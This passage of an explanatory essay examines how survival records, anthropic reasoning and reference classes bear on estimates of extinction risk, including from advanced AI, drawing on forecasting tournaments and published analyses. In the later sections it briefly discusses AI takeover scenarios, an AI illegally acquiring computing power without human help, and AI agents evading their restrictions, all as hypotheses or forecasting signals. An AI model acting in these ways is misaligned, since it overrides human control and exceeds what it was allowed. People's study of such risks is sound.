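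Thomas argues from two assumptions that this makes no difference. One is that Jack should regard being Jack and being Jill as equally likely, whatever the rate of eruptions. The other is that people should match their probabilities to known chances in ordinary situations, even if the outcome affects how many people ever live. He acknowledges that the second is controversial.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers in her world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should also give more weight to possible worlds with more observers. In the discussion under Rose's post, Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked out how much the choice between them matters. They assumed a planet that lasts at most two years, where the risk of extinction after the first year is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. The table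 gives the probability that someone alive in the second year should assign to the higher risk.

| Reasoning | One planet | Two planets with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Survival treated as guaranteed | 50% | 50% |

Trammell attributes the small difference at 38.5% to the doomsday argument, in which being early in history is evidence that history will be short. Finnveden found this convincing.

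SSA produces the full anthropic shadow only if there are a great many inhabited planets and an observer compares herself only with people at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford objects that this comparison group is arbitrary, because nobody can say whether our stage should mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed or 100,000 years after language began. Trammell knows of nobody who has argued for such a narrow comparison.

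Recent work on anthropic reasoning also makes the shadow look doubtful. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose that observers use all their evidence while allowing that it could have been different. They find that the choice of comparison group doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the group is large enough, whereas the shadow needs a very small one. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that such selection problems can arise for any set of things, not just observers.

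Selection matters much more for conclusions about other planets. Even if life is rare, somebody will find herself on an inhabited planet if the universe has enough of them. In a model from *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), an outsider who checks one planet and finds life should raise her estimate of how common life is. But when the number of planets is very large, an inhabitant who follows one of the rules the paper considers learns nothing about how common life is. Our long survival is good evidence that the Earth is fairly safe, but much weaker evidence about planets in general.

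Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the anthropic shadow and draws a more worrying conclusion from it. If we have survived by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. Even so, he thinks the Earth will probably stay habitable for at least millions of years. If we reject the shadow argument, our survival gives no reason to think we have been that lucky. The climate could still be fragile, but the evidence for that would have to come from climate science.

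### The background rate of human extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's record of survival to estimate a cap on the total extinction risk from natural causes, including causes that nobody has thought of. They assume a constant annual rate μ, so the likelihood of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Survival becomes ten times less likely than it would be at practically zero risk when μ reaches about 2.3/t, and a million times less likely when μ reaches about 13.8/t.

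| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk that makes survival ten times less likely | Annual risk that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

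These limits come from likelihoods, so a forecaster needs a prior to turn them into probabilities. For a 200,000-year record, the flat prior behind the T/(T + t) formula gives a 10% chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 87,000 a year. The formula puts the risk for next year at about 1 in 200,000. Starting the record at the origin of *Homo* makes the limits ten times stricter, but only if earlier human species faced much the same risk as ours.

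#### Checks for selection bias

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered whether the need for observers could have distorted these limits. They assumed that a further step, such as the development of language or science, had to happen after early humans appeared before anyone could study the record. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small however low the rate. The stricter limit in the table's first row rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the more cautious one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

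The bias stays small because a species at high risk of extinction has little time to complete the step. Suppose the step takes a million years on average but the species can expect to last only a thousand. The few species that complete it will usually have done so within about a thousand years, so their scientists will find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against a high risk.

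This reasoning fails if observers cannot appear early. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that develops it will have a survival record at least that long, whatever its extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had less than one chance in 200 million of lasting that long. Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also allow some chance that science could have come early. The researchers add that signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have been flexible.

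Thomas thinks the limits need no correction, even with a fixed delay. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers before dying out, then ask what the length of the record adds. But becoming observers required long survival, which is evidence too. The full evidence is that humans have lasted t years and became observers within that time. Its likelihood is

(chance of becoming observers within t years, given survival) × e^(−μt).

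The chance in brackets does not depend on μ, so it cancels when the forecaster compares different risks, and the original limits do not change. In practice the two sides differ by less than a factor of two unless the delay was almost fixed.

The dispute makes a similarly modest difference to cosmic disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the selection effect by using the Earth's formation date. If the universe often destroyed its planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred, at 95% confidence, that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's corresponding figure, from simple survival, is 4.5 billion years, so either method removes most of the worry about colliders.

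#### Evidence that does not depend on human survival

Other species could have died out and we would still be here to study them. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. The typical species of human or close human relative lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find both the mammal rates and these lifespans consistent with their more cautious limits.

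The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may be as frequent as one every 17,000 years, which would be close to the most cautious limit on the extinction rate if every eruption threatened extinction. But archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the Toba supereruption, and most great apes show no population decline at that time. If humans had only just escaped, we would expect more damage to other species.

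### Hazards that are missing from the record

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the whole record. If the risk has varied, the limits apply only to its average, and a sharp rise in the last century would hardly change an average over 200,000 years. The same method gives a limit of 1 in 35 a year for the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, compared with 1 in 87,000 for the whole record.

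The old record still has some use when modern conditions make a natural hazard worse. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made that risk at least 14 times as high as it was. That could be true, but it needs an explanation.

For nuclear war, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a near miss, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds that it would lead to war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. This calculation relies on Kennedy's judgement and a guess about nuclear winter, so it is much less reliable than the limit.

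Jessica Taylor argues in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* that surviving the Cold War is evidence about nuclear risk, even under the self-sampling assumption. Some people claim it is not, because we could not have observed anything else. Any bias from having only survivors' records would be tiny anyway if only one nuclear war in 1,000 were fatal to the species, because nearly every war would leave survivors to record it. With an even chance of war, survivors would underestimate that chance by 0.05%, according to the formula from Ćirković and colleagues.

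### Lists of technologies that turned out safe

A milder form of selection can distort which cases a forecaster uses for comparison. In a public debate on AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalled earlier fears about new technologies, including the belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The argument is that present fears about AI are probably mistaken because those earlier fears were.

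A list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved correct. Airships were dangerous, and some pesticides and food additives harmed people as critics had feared. Thomas gives a similar example about diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Whoever compiles a list of false alarms likewise chooses the entries after seeing how they turned out.

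A complete list would solve that problem, but it could not include a technology that had killed everyone. By Thomas's reasoning, the list would still be some evidence about the risk. If each of 100 new technologies had carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about one chance in 38,000 of surviving them all, so the risk was almost certainly lower. At 1% each, the chance of survival would have been 37%, so a risk of that size remains quite possible.

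Even this assumes that the technologies are exchangeable, but the safety of trains is very weak evidence that nuclear weapons are safe. If only three technologies so far could plausibly have killed everyone, the relevant record is too short to be reassuring, because humanity would have had a 73% chance of surviving all three even if each carried a 10% risk.

### Near misses

Defenders of such lists can reply that fatal technologies would rarely come without warning. If some inventions could kill everyone, others should have killed millions, and survivors would have recorded those disasters along with any narrow escapes. This is a good reply for hazards that come in many sizes, such as asteroids. Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, so scientists can use them to estimate the risk of a larger impact. Ćirković and colleagues accept this in principle, but warn that the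 number of asteroids may have changed over time.

Near misses are harder to interpret, because surviving one is also evidence that such events are less deadly than people feared. Suppose a forecaster has a record of ten decades, each with at most one crisis. She uses flat priors both for the chance of a crisis and for the chance that a crisis kills everyone, as Ćirković and colleagues do in a more general version of their model. If the record contains no crises, she puts the chance of one in the next decade at 1/12 and the chance that it would kill everyone at 1/2, so the risk of extinction is 4.2%. If it contains three crises, all survived, those chances become 1/3 and 1/5, and the risk is 6.7%. The flat priors make both risks too high for most real dangers, but the comparison is still useful. The three near misses raise her estimate by 60%, whereas they would have quadrupled it if she had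 already known how deadly a crisis was.

The absence of lesser accidents is not evidence of safety when a hazard has no smaller version. A collider that could destroy the Earth, for example, would not first destroy a town.

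## What the formulas say about human survival alongside advanced AI

The T/(T + t) formula can also estimate how likely humanity is to last the century. The end of 2100 is 74 years after the end of 2026, so humanity's chance of not lasting until then is 74/(T + 74), where T is the length of its record in years. The forecaster only has to choose when that record starts.

| Start of the record | Length in years (T) | Chance that humanity ends by 2100 | Chance that it ends in 2027 |
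|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.02% | 1 in 300,000 |
| Start of farming | 10,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Industrial Revolution | 250 | 23% | 1 in 251 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 48% | 1 in 82 |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 51% | 1 in 71 |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 95% | 1 in 5 |

Neither the reassuring top row nor the alarming bottom row is evidence about AI. AI didn't exist for nearly all of the past 300,000 years, so human survival over that period doesn't show whether people can survive alongside it. The record limits how high the average risk from natural causes could plausibly be, but the 0.02% would be the same whether the next AI systems were harmless or about to kill everyone.

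The 95% comes from the flat prior, since a four-year record does little to rule out very high hazards. The formula gives the same figure for anything that began in late 2022. For example, counting from the opening match of the football World Cup in Qatar, ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, also gives humanity a 95% chance of ending by 2100.

The rows differ only in start time, so two people who get different answers from the formula must disagree about which past years resemble the coming ones. Starting in 1945 assumes every year since the first nuclear weapons has been about equally dangerous and earlier years are irrelevant. Starting in 1956 assumes AI was as dangerous when it could barely play draughts as it is now. Many people who worry about AI think the danger will begin only when machines become more capable than people. On that view, the relevant record has not started, so T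 is zero and the formula makes extinction certain, the same absurd result it gives after a sudden jump in the hazard.

Someone using the formula at the end of 1966, ten years after the Dartmouth workshop, would have given humanity an 86% chance of ending by the end of 2026. That would have been a false alarm because nothing about AI in 1966 justified the forecast, though humanity's survival doesn't refute it by itself.

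Gott's argument assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but most people who ask whether humanity will survive AI are asking now because AI has changed. Their timing is not random, like that of a reporter who looks into a show only after its ticket sales collapse, though nobody knows whether the change in AI marks a beginning or an end. If it begins a long period of living safely alongside AI, an estimate that counts from 2022 is too pessimistic, just as Gott's rule underestimates how long a marriage will last when guests apply it at the wedding. If the change is a sign of danger, an estimate based on even a fairly short record could be too optimistic.

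### Drawing inventions from an urn

Counting technologies instead of years might seem to avoid having to choose a start time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn without looking. White balls are fairly harmless technologies. A black ball, which humanity has not yet drawn, is a technology that devastates the civilisation that invents it.

The forum post *A toy model for technological existential risk* (RobertHarling, 2020) combines this urn with Laplace's rule and treats a black ball as extinction. After n safe draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). The estimated risk for the next century depends on what counts as a draw.

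| What counts as one draw | Past draws | Draws in the next century | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year in the past 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

RobertHarling found by trial and error that the size of the unit hardly matters. Counting every $1 million of output as a draw would still give 90%, because the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones. That ratio is large for output because the calculation assumes the economy keeps growing by 2% a year. Choosing between years, lives and output therefore has the same effect as choosing the start time.

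Laplace's rule also requires inventions to be exchangeable, but nobody could have built a nuclear weapon before physicists discovered fission, and an invention that could kill everyone probably depends on many earlier ones. If such inventions tend to come late, a long run of harmless early inventions is likely whether or not a deadly one lies ahead. RobertHarling raises this possibility and is unsure whether it should raise or lower the estimate.

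People can also look at what they are drawing. A forecaster who knows that one invention is a better umbrella and another is a synthetic virus would give the virus a higher chance of causing extinction. The result of a draw is also not always final. Nuclear weapons count as a white ball only because no war has yet killed everyone, and later inventions can make them more or less dangerous.

Replying to the post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Laplace's rule tends to overestimate probabilities, and said he would allow some chance that the urn contains no black balls. With 250 past draws, Haldane's 50% prior that a black ball is impossible lowers the chance of extinction from 28% to 0.1%, and a 10% prior lowers it to 1%. But knowing how an engineered disease could kill nearly everyone would be a good reason to reject such a prior, however many harmless inventions had come before.

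RobertHarling's own conclusion is only that, if far more technological progress lies ahead than behind, we can't be confident that no invention will destroy humanity just because none has so far. This is much more modest than any figure in the table. It seems right, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff searched more thoroughly for comparable cases. He looked for sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and measured how often they ended in catastrophe. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the sets.

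| Reference class | Range of estimates over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |

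He gives the most weight to what happened to other species, because people often compare humans facing superhuman AI to animals facing humans. Half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. However, he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is about 6%. The average across all 450 primate species is 0.1%. He also looked at mammals introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species's chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

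These figures cover the entire existence of a species, so he had to decide how much of the effect would come within fifty years. He gave equal weight to two possibilities. If AI changes the world only as fast as a biological species does, fifty years is too short for it to cause many extinctions. If its effects depend on how much computation it performs, it could do in fifty years what took humans tens of thousands of years.

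The second-largest weight goes to other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Freitas-Groff suspects these estimates are too low for AI, because a system pursuing a goal might hunt down survivors, unlike an accident. He adds that one could also argue they are too high, since scientists have established some of these dangers much more firmly than the danger from AI.

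The estimate from earlier inventions is a version of the rule of succession. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. He used the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record instead of one of each. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is then

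0.5/(n + 1) = 1/(2n + 2).

For ten harmless categories of invention, this gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%, compared with 1 in 12 under Laplace's rule. Those ten cases are very weak evidence, because humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all even if each category had carried a 37% risk of extinction. Freitas-Groff thinks the 4.5% should perhaps be an upper bound, since the prior starts at 50% and leaves out everything else people know.

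How Freitas-Groff combines the classes matters as much as what is in them. The ordinary weighted average is about 4%, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, is about 0.03%. The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimates, while the geometric mean gives very low ones far more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is 5%, and their geometric mean is 0.1%. Someone who accepts all of his data could therefore reach either answer, though the two differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

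He also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans might come under AI control, and his priors ranged from 5% to 60%. Gorillas are not extinct, but their future depends on what humans decide. If people's future came to depend on AI in the same way, that would still count as success under a formula for the survival of the human species.

### What a base rate can justify

People who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction often argue that such events have a very low base rate, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. The best argument for this is that extinction requires nearly everyone to die, including people in places that are very hard to reach. That argument doesn't rely on counting years or inventions. Freitas-Groff considers it a plausible reason to start with the risk of extinction in general before asking what is special about AI.

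In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander shows how easy it is to find a competing base rate. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests an extinction rate near 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100%. He calls this exchange by its common name, "reference class tennis", and concludes that base rates leave people with the same arguments they had before.

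Alexander's second count is doubtful because an ancestral species can also disappear by evolving into its successor. When Freitas-Groff leaves out such cases, he finds that new species very rarely cause others to go extinct. He accepts that people can keep switching reference classes, but he thinks the exercise is still useful because some classes are more plausible than others and it shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on.

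In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no reference class is similar enough to AI to give a reliable estimate of the risk. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also see no good theory for estimating the risk, unlike the one available for asteroids.

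Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions would help. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She could exaggerate the risk of rare disasters ten-thousandfold with almost no effect on her Brier score, a common measure of accuracy based on squared errors. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a 95% chance of detecting which forecaster was better would require about a trillion forecasts if the two forecast different events, or roughly 100,000 if they forecast the same ones. Even 100,000 is far more than anyone will make.

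They don't object to academic forecasts, but they think a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting openly available models, owes them a better explanation than somebody's guess. However, if AI has no valid reference class, nobody can use one to show that the risk is negligible. A government that leaves AI alone is also making a decision about an uncertain risk, and it owes an explanation to the people who would bear that risk.

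Alexander also argues that our inability to predict AI's effects does not show that it is safe. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press, and that society should go ahead. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, Alexander replied, we would have no idea what was going to happen, but we would not conclude that we were safe. He estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and said that people who think the risk is low should give reasons for thinking so.

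Cowen gives one reason to distrust high estimates of the risk. He thinks it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a society would hold together, so people who argue about the future at length tend to become more pessimistic. This is a fair warning, but it does not show how far off their estimates are.

Ignorance does not justify a high probability of doom either. Alexander suggests assigning a 50% probability to a statement when totally uncertain about it, but this has the same problem as the example of the book of unknown colour. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier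 ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi then points out that some ways of detecting and disabling dangerous AI require harmless AI or a ban on the research, so they would be unavailable if those earlier safeguards had failed. Allowing for this raises the chance of doom to about 10%. If there are instead four more ways to survive that nobody has thought of, each with an even chance of failing, the original 6.25% falls to 0.39%. The forecaster is equally ignorant in every version, so she can't use her ignorance to choose between these numbers.

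*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would find no uniquely correct probability for an unprecedented catastrophe. Reasonable people start from different theories of how AI might lead to disaster. Another uneventful year fits the optimistic theories about as well as the pessimistic ones, so updating on it by Bayes's rule barely reduces their disagreement. By contrast, observations of an asteroid's orbit will bring nearly everyone to the same estimate of the risk, even if nothing of its size has hit the Earth before.

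A thousand years of safe AI would be excellent evidence against the theory that AI carries a constant 1% risk of extinction every year, because humanity would have only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving that long if the theory were true. The claim that even a thousand safe years would not settle the matter is therefore too strong. It holds up much better for a theory on which AI is harmless until it surpasses people and very dangerous afterwards. Safe years before that threshold are no evidence against this theory, because it predicts them. People can still learn about the danger in other ways, such as studying how AI systems pursue goals and whether their developers can correct them.

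### What forecasters have relied on

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to discuss such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

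T/(T + t) gives the superforecasters' 1% for all causes only if the record starts in about 5700 BC, and the experts' 6% only if it starts in about AD 800. No event at either date makes it a sensible starting point. The participants didn't use the formula, but combined several kinds of evidence and weighted them by judgement.

Participants did cite base rates in their written explanations. One team argued that killing almost everyone would be so difficult that extinction was very unlikely even on the most generous reading of the base rate. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps ten thousand belong to isolated peoples who need nothing from the outside world. Since the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, an AI system would have to seek such people out or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Participants who gave higher estimates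 replied that AI could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

Several teams also applied a persistence prior to AI research itself, pointing out that AI had repeatedly fallen short of bold predictions. A superforecaster who took part later recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was more of the same hype. This probably lowered their estimates of the danger. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about AGI therefore explain much of why the figures were low, but not why the two groups still differed by a factor of six under that assumption.

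Nine of the eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up debate were superforecasters, according to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Superforecasters tend to begin with a base rate and adjust it. This method has worked well for them on political and economic questions with many precedents, but that record isn't enough to show that it works for a change without precedent.

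By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

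Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended existing trends or one that predicted no change, which is the crudest persistence prior. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The T/(T + t) formula can also be applied to trends. If rapid AI progress has lasted fourteen years, the formula gives it even odds of lasting another fourteen.

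These results do not show whose estimates of extinction risk are better, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The mathematics competition result gives superforecasters good reason to raise a low estimate that rested on doubts about AI progress, but little reason to raise one that rested on the difficulty of killing everyone.

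Researchers also don't know how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, according to the economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament and spoke about it in episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples.

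In notes published by the professional forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one member suggested estimating a base rate for unanticipated catastrophes by counting the past disasters that would have been surprises at the time. The notes also include a worry that Bayesian reasoning breaks down when the right category is missing from the list of hypotheses. Although the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong, it still rated unlisted dangers among the most probable sources of catastrophe.

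In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the estimates depended on the assumed speed of AI progress, much as the formula's result depends on the start time. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to introduce safeguards before a catastrophe on that scale could happen.

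### What a count of zero leaves out

The yearly count of AI catastrophes has been zero so far. The count would be the same whether nothing went wrong or people narrowly avoided a disaster, and it ignores what AI systems became able to do. It also leaves out dangers nobody has met before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts work systematically through possible catastrophes before trying to estimate their probabilities.

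Precursors, events that might come before a catastrophe, can supply some of the missing evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. The count of catastrophes stayed at zero, but the episode gave evidence about the kind of attack AI could make possible and how at least one company would respond.

Forecasters disagreed about what Anthropic's decision meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked when a major government would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasters who expected this soon saw the decision as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough for a government to step in. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners'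 access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as blocking a release under the survey's rules, because both models were already on the market.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses a very similar imaginary case, in which a company's new model finds many unknown software flaws. One person concludes that AI is getting harder to control and raises her estimate of the risk. Another expects the news to prompt regulators to act and lowers his estimate. More such events could move their estimates further apart.

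The proposed remedy is that people who disagree choose a precursor in advance and agree on what it would mean. One suggestion is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power without human help. Suppose they agree that this has a 30% chance of happening within five years if AI is as dangerous as the pessimists think, and a 3% chance if it isn't. Someone who initially gives the pessimists a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 71% if it happens. If five years pass without it, she should lower her estimate to 15%. Its absence would therefore be evidence of safety, but much weaker than the evidence of danger if it happened.

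More serious precursors may follow. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both think that such an event, if it occurs, has an even chance of coming by 2035. They think the most likely causes are cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

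Even a disaster of that size would be weak evidence about extinction. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises the common assumption that a precedent gives a similar but vastly larger event at least a 1% or 5% chance. Warehouses burn down every week, but that doesn't give a fire a 1% chance of destroying a country, because fires run out of fuel and people put them out. A forecaster extrapolating from a small event to a large one has to know whether anything similar would stop the event from growing.

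Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance of AI killing eight billion people from a database of incidents. At most a few dozen of these, and probably fewer than ten, involved AI systems killing anyone. One of his fitted curves gave a higher risk for a single year than he found for all AI companies since 1982, which he attributed to a fluke of the fit. With so few fatal incidents to work from, he was very sceptical of any extrapolation to extinction.

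Incident records are better suited to narrower questions, such as how often AI agents evade their restrictions per million hours of use and how quickly people notice. If evasions became more frequent while developers were trying to reduce them, that would be good evidence that the developers' methods were failing. Whether such a failure could kill everyone would still depend on the systems' abilities and on what people could do to stop them.
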